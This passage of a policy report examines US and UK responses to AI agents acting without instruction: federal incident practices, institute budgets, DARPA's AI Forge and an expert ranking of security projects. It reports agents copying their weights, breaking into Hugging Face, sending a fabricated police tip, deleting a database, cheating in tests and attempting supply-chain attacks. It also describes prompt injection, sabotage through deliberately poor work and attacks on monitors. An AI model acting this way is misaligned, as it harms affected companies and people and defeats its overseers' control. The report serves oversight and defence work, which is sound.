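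The commitments that company leaders have signed and the practices that federal agencies published in October are also voluntary. In August, more than 120 technology organisations proposed a shared system for tracking and reporting rogue agents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, first asked OpenAI for records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power. Eight days later, having decided that voluntary cooperation was not enough, he called for mandatory disclosure across the industry.

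## The October 2026 federal practices for agents that act without instruction

On 16 October 2026, three months after the breach of Hugging Face, NIST's testing centre CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the strongest evidence against the second step of the claim, that restraining a company's own model lies outside the agencies' missions, because in it the agencies advise companies on the problem and ask them to report cases of it.

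### What counts as a control incident

A control incident occurs when an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. These limits can be implicit, so copying weights can count even if the company has no written rule against it. The incident can happen during development, testing or everyday use, and it counts even if nobody outside the company notices any effect.

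The agencies call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. They have therefore defined a kind of incident that involves no foreign adversary.

They contrast this with the older definition in section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code, under which an incident is an event that unlawfully endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a computer system. A violation of the law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy also counts, as does an imminent threat of one. A cybersecurity incident is one in which a system or its information is the target, whereas a control incident is one in which an AI system is the source.

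Suppose a spy on a company's staff copies the weights of its best model to a server abroad. This is a cybersecurity incident, because the spy has jeopardised the confidentiality of the company's information. It is not a control incident, because no AI agent acted without instruction. That would still be true if the spy had told an agent to do the copying.

Suppose an attacker hides text on a web page telling any agent that reads it to send its files to a certain address, and the company's coding agent obeys. This trick, called prompt injection, again causes a cybersecurity incident. It is not a control incident either, because the agencies count the agent's action as instructed, although the company never wanted it.

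Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up training software, and the agent copies its own weights to an outside server without anyone telling it to. This is a control incident, and it is also a cybersecurity incident because the weights are no longer confidential and the agent has broken the company's security policy.

The older definition already covers both spies and agents that copy themselves. The new term is useful because it changes what the company looks for after an incident. Investigators of a theft look for the intruder and close the way in. If an agent has copied itself, there is no intruder, and the company should also check similar agents, which may be doing the same thing, as the agencies ask.

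The new term also covers some events that harm no computer system. The agencies' examples include an agent that makes unauthorised payments, contacts outsiders without permission or moves machinery in ways it should not.

Some cases are hard to classify. In a sense, Anthropic had instructed its model to attack the real company whose web address matched that of a fictional target. But the agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake, so Anthropic could reasonably have reported the case as one.

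Sabotage fits the definition less well than self-exfiltration does. Suppose a model has to test a new safety method and deliberately runs the tests badly so that the method looks useless. It used only the files and tools the company gave it. An investigator could argue that it broke an implicit policy of doing honest work. But the agencies' wording is about the scope of the task and human oversight, and a model can do bad work without obviously going outside either.

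The agencies are much clearer about the other two dangers, self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment, though they don't use those terms. They advise companies to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

#### A low threshold

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight that leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The agencies' definition of a control incident does not require anything close to catastrophe. They also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

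The low threshold is sensible, because the most useful warnings come before anyone gets hurt. The state reporting laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. However, the agencies leave a common severity scale to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria, so two companies could disagree about whether the same behaviour was "significant".

The NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely when it announced the document on 20 October, calling them significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Under that wording, a hijacked agent would count, because its user did not intend the theft, while an agent that broke its limits without affecting anything outside the test might not. The joint document excludes the first case and includes the second, so a company that relied on the announcement could report the wrong events.

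### The five stages and ten practices

The agencies arrange their practices in the order in which a company would deal with an incident.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place |
| | 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour |
| | 4. Test the monitors and protect them from interference |
| Respond | 5. Keep and study the evidence |
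| | 6. Limit the harm and stop the agents responsible |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before agents restart |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected |
| | 9. Tell the government |
| | 10. Inform the public |

The first practice contains ten technical measures, nine of them with references to existing NIST cybersecurity guidance. The other measure is to tell the agent clearly what its task is and what it must not do, which would not apply to a firewall. The references suggest that the agencies expect much of ordinary cybersecurity to carry over to preparing for agents that act without instruction. A company that has already restricted its accounts and outbound traffic to keep out spies has done part of what the agencies recommend, though it may still have to extend those restrictions to its agents.

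Less carries over at the later stages, because some of the advice there applies only to models. National Law Review describes a recommendation for "training-safe recovery" from incidents that happen during a model's training. The agencies want companies to recover without reinforcing the original behaviour or making later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a company penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses.

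The agencies also recommend that people verify the key facts of an incident, and that any models used to cross-check those facts come from a different family than the model under investigation. They warn that an agent's output might contain an attack on the monitor reading it, and that monitors should treat it accordingly. A security team concerned only with foreign intelligence services would have little reason to give this advice. It belongs to AI control, though the agencies present it as incident management.

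### Who should report what, and to whom

The organisation that trained or tested the agent makes most of the reports.

| Recipient | What the recipient should get | Duty or request |
|---|---|---|
| Affected parties, including those whose systems the agent only passed through | Notice of the compromise, with timelines and transcripts for their own investigators | Request, unless another law or a contract applies |
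| CISA and law enforcement | Whatever existing law requires | Duty where a law applies |
| CAISSI and the NSA's centre | Details of control incidents and near-misses, especially what the agent did without permission and why | Request |
| The public | An account of the incident, as early as feasible where appropriate | Request, unless a law requires disclosure |

The agencies also want each company to set up a channel through which outsiders can tell it that an agent has turned up on their systems.

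The reports to CAISSI and the NSA are the new practice that matters most for the claim, because the NSA cannot learn what a company's own agents are doing by intercepting foreign messages. If companies report their near-misses, the government can compare cases that no single company could connect. The reports will help other companies only if the agencies share the lessons with them.

Companies also have reasons not to send near-miss reports. The practices call for keeping detailed evidence, such as records of a model's reasoning and of blocked actions. National Law Review warns that the agencies' definitions will influence what opponents ask for in lawsuits, and that the document does not address legal privilege. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against describing in writing a near-miss that nobody outside the company knows about. CISA can protect some voluntary submissions from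 disclosure under a critical infrastructure programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, but the requested near-miss reports go to CAISSI and the NSA.

Even willing companies may record incidents in ways that are hard to compare. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, proposes a short standard record of the agent's assignment, what it did beyond that assignment, the evidence, any effect on outsiders and the conditions for resuming work. The record would separate observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intent. The article concedes that protected logs and independent evaluations are expensive, and that a standard only the largest companies could meet would leave smaller research teams less able to find dangerous failures.

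### Money, staff and enforcement

The practices seem to have come with no new money, staff or penalties. The NSA mentioned none in its announcement, and neither did ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* or The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, which report what the other two agencies announced.

CAISSI was short of resources before it took on this work. By May, when it signed agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said at the time that the centre had less manpower, technical staff and computing power than the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Its staff will now also have to read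 incident reports, and interpreting a long record of an agent's actions takes expertise.

Although this guidance came without money, it resembles some of the agencies' help against foreign adversaries. Five weeks earlier, the NSA, CISA and the FBI had published their advisory on Chinese distillation, which was also public advice that companies could ignore. If the September advisory counts as state assistance, the October guidance must count too. The agencies' help against foreign adversaries and against misaligned models may still differ in the classified briefings and secret budgets behind it.

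The NSA also has a narrower role in the document than its signature suggests. In its announcement, the agency called the guidance "particularly crucial" for network defenders in the AI and cybersecurity industries and for people who protect national security systems across the military and its suppliers. The NSA is already responsible for protecting those systems from any threat. Its request for reports from private developers about their agents is new, but the agency has not accepted a duty to watch over their research clusters.

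#### What the law adds

The practices are not legal or compliance guidance, and the agencies cannot fine a company for ignoring them. Courts could still give them some force. If an agent damaged another company's systems, that company's lawyers could ask why the agent's developer had not followed published federal advice. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer has behaved reasonably, and their definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

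The request to meet existing reporting duties has little effect for now, because few such duties cover AI developers. In November, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The rule that will require critical infrastructure operators to report incidents within 72 hours went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). A Senate bill would set the same deadline for security incidents at the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, as The Vanguard USA notes.

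The incident form that CISA released on 9 November does not reflect the definition that the agency helped to write. Companies use the form to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and the questions about what happened use a framework that describes the behaviour of adversaries. A company reporting an agent that had acted on its own would have to choose one of these categories, perhaps insider threat, even though most federal rules define an insider as a person.

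#### Training and testing first

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA singled out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", the kind involved in several of the summer's incidents. The practices may also apply to businesses that only use agents.

In May, for example, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups, according to IT Brew. The agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands. PocketOS was not testing a new model, and it most needed ordinary advice about permissions.

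The document offers even less to outside victims. A security company executive notes in TechRadar that none of the victims he lists from the incidents AI companies disclosed between July and October was training or testing an agent when it was hit. He also argues that the definition leaves a gap by excluding hijacked agents. This second objection is weaker, because a hijacking is still a cybersecurity incident, and companies already have guidance for those. Including hijackings would also have blurred the distinction that makes the new term useful.

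His point about delay is stronger. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company discovered it 72 days later. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. Google took about four months to confirm a breach from May. Asking developers to notify victims promptly doesn't shorten the time it takes them to discover an incident, so in a case like Anthropic's, better monitoring would have helped the victim more than a stricter reporting rule.

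### Whether the change began before the July breach

The earlier record shows that NIST, at least, had begun to address misaligned models before one broke into another company, which suggests that the October document was not only a reaction to bad publicity.

In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI cybersecurity incidents. Its definition of an incident, which NIST staff later quoted, covered threats to the AI system and to whatever depended on it. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan used broader language, asking the government to prepare for harm to critical services "if systems fail", with or without an attacker. It also told NIST to work on standards for the response.

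NIST then organised a workshop. Its web page for the event, online by 31 March 2026, described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". The October document draws the same distinction.

Two NIST officials developed the idea at the workshop on 14 May. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed one category for attacks on AI, with "AI as the object", and another for harm that AI causes, with "AI as the subject". They listed model theft as an attack, and their examples of malfunction included reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means that its designers did not intend. Two months later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been attempting reward hacking. Hugging Face had sent a panellist to the workshop to discuss who is responsible for what when agents cause an incident.

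An industry presentation at NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) described incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body. The October practices adopted part of this idea as a request, naming CAISSI and the NSA as recipients.

By 1 May, CISA, the NSA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts had also urged "careful adoption" of AI agents, TechTarget reported. The six agencies' guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, divides the risks into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability, according to Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*.

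The separate class for behaviour matters because it covers what an agent does, whereas excessive permissions and poor configuration are faults in how people set the agent up. But this guidance was for organisations adopting agents in critical infrastructure and defence, not for AI companies restraining unreleased models in their own laboratories. The behaviour class is also broad, so it ties the risk to misalignment less precisely than the October definition does.

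The breach probably still influenced what came next. In May, Raunak and Cihon had grouped malfunctions with deliberate misuse, such as a foreign state using a model for cyberattacks, in one category of harm caused by AI. Their examples of malfunction did not include an agent that escapes from a test or copies its weights. By October, the agencies had separated uninstructed action from misuse and put first training and testing, the stages in which the summer's incidents had occurred. Given the earlier work, some federal guidance on unintended actions would probably have appeared without the breach, but perhaps later and with less attention to what happens inside AI companies.

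### What NIST plans next

NIST published its account of the workshop on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. More than 400 people had taken part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Because the report came out after the breach, it is weaker evidence than the slides of what officials thought in May.

Participants described several ways ordinary incident response fails with agents. Conventional monitoring may miss an agent's unauthorised actions. Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that can use many connected services. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently to similar inputs, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains. The last two problems arise whether an agent misbehaves on its own or an attacker has hijacked it, so research on them would help defend against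 both.

NIST intends to update SP 800-61, its main guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk. It also plans to create a community for exchanging lessons and to keep involving its AI consortium's Task Group 8, which works on monitoring and containing agents. Members of that group had already commented on the October practices.

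The possible split will be a fair test of how firmly NIST has made misaligned models part of its regular work. If both parts appear, the standard guide will give security teams advice on misaligned agents that nobody has attacked. If only Part A appears, the guide will remain mostly about adversaries, and companies will have to find that advice in separate voluntary documents. NIST has set no deadline for either part.

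## Public money for control research in the United States and Britain

The October practices call for AI companies to report near-misses to CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has a budget of about $10 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly eight times as much and spends part of it studying models that act against their instructions. The United States also has a research programme that includes AI control among its three subjects, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, leads it rather than CAISSI.

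### The American testing centre

CAISSI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law under a new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to vote for the money separately. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

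Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. $20 million would be about a quarter of AISI's budget, and $100 million would exceed it.

In July, the day after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte told a hearing that the breach made the centre's work more urgent. He was using an incident with no foreign attacker to argue for giving a security agency more money, which counts against the claim. But a bigger budget would not necessarily pay for control research. CAISSI's listed tasks concern dangerous abilities and adversaries' systems, and at the same hearing Michael Kratsios of the White House said the centre needed resources for testing and evaluating models.

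The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. One joint assessment, of the Chinese model Kimi K3, still came out in July on AISI's website. In August, members of Congress began asking why the administration had stopped publication.

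On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre influence and perhaps money.

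The halt to publication is probably the more immediate problem for work on misaligned models. If the centre no longer publishes what it learns from its own tests, it may not share lessons from companies' near-misses either.

### AI Forge, the Action Plan's control programme

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control, and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). The plan said this work was needed because models are unpredictable, which makes them hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

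DARPA launched the programme as AI Forge, together with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and with CAISSI's help. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published in June, sets out the research problems the participants had agreed on.

The control problems apply even when there is no outside attacker. In the problem on sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, researchers are to assume that the agent inside may be untrustworthy. The first reason listed is "internal misalignment", in which the agent's learned goals diverge from what its operator intended.

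| Control problem | What researchers should develop | Danger it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability | Models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for guidance | Misalignment itself |
| Provenance | A verifiable record of what is running, what has changed and which parts an AI wrote | Sabotage, rogue internal deployment |
| Sandboxing | Provable limits on an agent's actions, permissions and data flows | Self-exfiltration, rogue internal deployment |
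| Intervention during use | Automatic ways to correct an agent or take away its tools | All three, if the warning signs are reliable |
| Predictive evaluation | Tests that agents cannot game and that probe for deception | Sabotage |

The last column is an inference from DARPA's descriptions, which concern military missions and seldom mention AI companies' own computers. DARPA uses "control" more broadly than control researchers do, to mean any technique for making a system reliably carry out human intent. Most control researchers would therefore call the first problem alignment. Sandboxing and intervention during use come closest to what these researchers mean by control.

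The robustness problems assume a "thinking adversary", but some of that research could also help against misaligned models. For example, DARPA wants groups of agents to detect and isolate members that an enemy has subverted. Such a method might also isolate an agent that misbehaved without enemy interference. It would have been relevant at OpenAI, where one agent paused over the attack on Hugging Face and another told it to proceed.

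#### Whether the programme has money

The only published total is $40 million, from a Department of War release about an agreement with NSF. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the release under the title *United States*. The release doesn't include the period the money covers or how it is divided among the three subjects.

DARPA's programme manager, Marge (2026), told universities in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first round had a limit of $1.5 million per project, plus cloud computing, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. At $1.5 million each, the whole $40 million would pay for 26 projects. If a third of them dealt with control, those eight or nine projects would receive about $13 million, somewhat more than CAISSI's annual budget.

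DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could do, according to its *AI Forge* programme page. But in August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, the programme's forum still listed no active projects. The forum expects to invite new proposals about every six months.

Only American universities and military academies can apply, and only citizens and permanent residents can lead a project. Other researchers can join as partners or consultants if the administrators approve. These rules suit a defence programme, but much of the control research described in earlier sections comes from non-profit groups such as Redwood Research, which could not apply by themselves.

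AI Forge supports one step of the claim and weakens another. DARPA writes that the problems on its list lack "immediate commercial payoff", so private industry leaves them underfunded. This agrees with the third step, that companies will not pay enough. But DARPA also offers to fund work on these problems, which undercuts the second step, that such work lies outside the agencies' missions.

DARPA's argument also applies less well to an AI company's own computers than to a battlefield. Few commercial customers need an agent that works across several levels of secrecy, but every company that uses coding agents has a reason to keep them within set limits. Companies will still be able to use the results, because DARPA expects researchers to release them under permissive open-source licences.

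### Other American research programmes

DARPA's CLARA programme, which began in February 2026, aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can verify how the combined system behaves, according to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026). The programme does not assume an outside attacker. Awards are up to $2 million over two years, according to Granted AI, a grant-listing site. DARPA presents CLARA as an alternative to attaching reasoning tools to a large language model, so its methods may not transfer to the agents that AI companies now use.

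Most of the other programmes either assume an attacker or have nothing to do with protecting AI:

- **NSF's CyberAICorps** gives scholarships to students who will work in government. The first awards, in July 2026, went to 14 colleges and universities. Students learn to use AI for cyber defence and to build AI systems that withstand cyberattacks, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards*.
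- **IARPA**, the intelligence agencies' research arm, announced five AI programmes in April 2026. They apply AI to circuit design, satellite monitoring, coded language, locating videos and assessing neurological conditions, as Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, describes. None concerns control, though IARPA is also a sponsor of AI Forge.
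- **Two older programmes** both assumed an attacker. DARPA's GARD sought defences against inputs designed to fool a model, and IARPA's TrojAI sought ways to find backdoors that somebody had hidden in one. A method that finds planted behaviour might also find some that arose in training.

Defence agencies could pay for control work without starting a research programme. In October 2025, Apollo Research proposed that the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security write tests for scheming and for control into contracts for prototypes. The contracts would set acceptable failure rates, for instance for how often a model tries to disable its oversight, and a prototype would have to meet them to count as a success. The agencies could use their existing authority to sign agreements outside the normal purchasing rules. The money would come from the much larger budgets for buying AI. Apollo sells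 this kind of testing, so it could benefit from the proposal.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) plans to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all, down from £66 million in 2025/26. DSIT says this is enough to maintain current operations. With inflation of 2% a year, the annual sum would be worth about 6% less in the final year than in the first.

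AISI's £60 million is about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, which fits the Associated Press's report that CAISSI has about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's, but the published budgets fit the Associated Press's ratio better.

AISI is a directorate of DSIT. It measures the risks of AI and also develops and tests ways to reduce them, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT says AISI has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

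DSIT publishes AISI's budget as a single line, which does not show how much goes to control and alignment. Even an eighth of that budget would equal all of CAISSI's funding. AISI's publications give a rough idea of its priorities. About a quarter of the 41 posts in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* from February to October 2026 deal with models that cheat, sabotage, break out of test environments or escape oversight. Many of the others deal with hacking, biology and testing methods.

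#### What it published on control in 2026

The most important publication for the claim came out in July, when AISI's Control Red Team described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of leading AI companies. This is a familiar form of state security assistance, in which government experts try to defeat a company's defences and report what they find, but these defences are meant to restrain the company's own models. Most of the leading companies are American, so British taxpayers are probably funding work that helps protect American companies from their own models.

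AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) set up four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. This is reassuring about those models in those tests, but capable agents can sometimes detect a test, as DARPA also warns, and may then behave better than usual.

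In March AISI released a set of tasks that measure whether agents can break out of the containers they run in. In April it put an agent in a sandbox and tried to hide the sandbox's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

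In September AISI ran simulations to test how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. The model did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

AISI's latest control study, from November, is about the tests that companies use to show that a monitor works (UK AISI). Testers have to choose how the misbehaving model will attack, and AISI found that this choice can make the results misleading. For instance, a monitor that catches frequent, clumsy sabotage might miss a model that waits for one good opportunity, and a company that tested only the first kind of attack would then trust the monitor too much.

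Despite its expertise, AISI had an incident of its own, in which agents tried to get malicious code into a free software project. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October AISI published changes to the security of its tests and an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

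### The Alignment Project

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that began on 30 July 2025, a week after the American Action Plan. It pays for "mitigations for safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems", according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. The fund covers alignment research in general, so only some of the work is control research in the narrow sense.

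The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60, or about one in 13. It announced the grants in February 2026, less than seven months after the fund opened. AI Forge, which the White House had called for at almost the same time as the fund's opening, still had no active projects six months after UK AISI announced its grants.

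By February the fund had grown from about £15 million to £27 million. If AISI had spent it all on the first 60 projects, the average grant would have been £450,000. The true average is probably lower, because the government was still planning a second round.

Much of the £27 million may not be British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft and several charities and investors. AISI has not published a full breakdown, so comparisons of British and American spending should not simply add the fund to AISI's £60 million a year.

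The fund's future is uncertain. In February the UK government expected a second round in the summer of 2026 (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). UK AISI later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Britain can distribute this kind of money quickly, but it has not yet shown that it will do so regularly.

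### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

Britain has a separate body for threats from hostile states, the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The government announced it in November 2024 at a NATO conference on cyber defence, with £8.22 million of initial funding. Pat McFadden, the minister who launched it, warned mainly about Russia and spoke of an AI arms race. The laboratory's partners include GCHQ (Britain's counterpart to the NSA) and universities such as Oxford.

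The laboratory studies how adversaries could use AI against Britain or attack British AI systems. Some of its research may help with misaligned models, for the same reasons as DARPA's work on robustness, but the government did not create it for that purpose.

Some of AISI's own grants also fund protection against people who misuse AI. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for research on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

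Based on public figures, Britain gives far more to AISI, which works on both kinds of danger, than it initially gave to the laboratory that studies threats from hostile states. If the claim were true, we would expect the opposite.

### What the figures leave out

Secret budgets could reverse that comparison. GCHQ does not publish what it spends on protecting AI, and the amount could be much larger than the laboratory's £8.22 million.

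The American figures have the same problem. DARPA's 2026 budget request included $974 million for a line called DAT-06, according to Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026). That is 24 times the published sum for AI Forge. The line pays for classified programmes that the public budget documents do not describe, according to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*. Nothing public shows that any of this money goes to AI security, against either spies or misaligned models, but a fairly small part of it would change the totals.

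The eight-to-one ratio between AISI and CAISI is also a poor measure of how much each country spends on control research. CAISI mostly tests models and writes standards. AISI also does its own research, whereas in the United States DARPA pays for much of this kind of research. Adding AI Forge to the American side would narrow the gap, but the amount can't be calculated without knowing how many years the $40 million has to last.

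These sums leave out some help. AISI's alignment and control staff advise the Alignment Project's researchers, who can also use up to £5 million of computing credits from Amazon, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. CAISSI's staff helped choose the research problems for AI Forge. Both governments also depend on companies to let them test unreleased models, and a researcher without that access would find a substitute expensive or impossible to obtain.

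### Why the two countries differ

The officials quoted in the coverage of CAISSI give practical reasons for its condition, and none has argued against control research. Kratsios told the House that the government struggles to recruit experts who could easily earn more in the private sector, and agreed that the centre would benefit from more resources. Brian Babin, the science committee's chairman, also wanted to authorise more than $20 million, but without endangering the bill. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House.

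The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he has asked his science advisers to write.

British ministers have presented the Alignment Project as a way to build public confidence while AI spreads through public services. DARPA gives a similar reason for AI Forge, which is meant to make models reliable enough for the armed forces to use. Officials in both countries therefore justify control research partly as a way to increase the use of AI, which makes the research easier to fund for a government that wants rapid adoption.

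Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. It also notes that neither companies nor federal officials have to listen to CAISI, which had little influence on the decision to block two Anthropic models in June. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it is better connected in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025.

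Politics explains CAISI's troubles in 2026 better than it explains the centre's small budget. The $10 million dates from fiscal year 2024, when Biden was president and the centre still had "safety" in its name. A lack of expertise doesn't explain the budget well either, since the centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led language model alignment at OpenAI.

The American and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, but the new names are a poor guide to their work. A month after Britain's became the AI Security Institute, it published its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control.

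Most of the difference probably comes from the two bodies' parent departments and mandates. AISI belongs to a science ministry that plans to spend £58.5 billion on research over four years, about 0.4% of it on AISI. The ministry has already planned AISI's funding to 2030, and AISI's job includes finding ways to reduce risks. CAISI belongs to a standards agency, depends on annual funding from Congress, and has mostly measurement tasks.

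The White House gave the lead on control research to DARPA, which already knew how to run such programmes. The choice was reasonable, but it ties the research to military needs. DARPA may well fund methods that an AI company could use to stop a model from running unsupervised on the company's network, but no American agency is known to have the specific job of funding them.

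## What the funding pattern means for priorities in control research

Both governments now fund some work on models that act without instruction, so the advice that control researchers prioritise this work cannot rest on a lack of public money. It could still be good advice if an additional dollar or researcher would achieve more there than in defence against espionage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker et al., July 2026) compares projects of both kinds.

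### How the experts ranked the work

Researchers from Irregular and RAND interviewed five specialists and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society then met at a workshop, where they added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts judged how difficult each project would be, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work. The final list had 68 projects.

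Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. A 5 counts ten times as much as a 4, so a project's high average comes mainly from 5s.

Irregular, which sells security assessments, helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, declared an interest on the other side of the comparison because he co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND asked reviewers without a financial stake to check whether the method favoured the authors' businesses.

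| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter states from theft or sabotage | 46.89 (1st) | 0.18 |
| Sharing threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 (2nd) | 0.14 |
| Governable rules for how models interact with the outside world | 46.00 (3rd) | 0.03 |
| Provable limits on an unaligned model's actions, such as self-exfiltration | 35.20 (10th) | 0.03 |
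| Threat modelling of AI that attacks the infrastructure hosting it | 29.13 (outside the top ten) | 0.65 (5th as published) |
| Government background checks for AI companies' staff | 24.20 (outside the top ten) | 0.48 (10th as published) |

The workshop's participants ranked deterring states first for importance, which fits the claim. But the projects they ranked third and tenth were both labelled "AI Control" on the workshop's list, so they did not consider control a minor concern.

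The ranking also depends on very few votes. Only one set of marks for threat modelling fits the published averages and spreads: two 5s, three 4s and three 3s, from eight people. If one of them had given it a 5 instead of a 4, its average would have risen from 29 to 40, and it would have come sixth. Its absence from the top ten is therefore weak evidence that experts care less about models attacking their hosts than about foreign theft.

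Deterrence's first place is no more certain. Nine people rated it, and their ratings varied more than those for the rules on how models interact with the outside world. If one person had rated those rules higher, they could have ranked first.

### What the cost-effectiveness score counts

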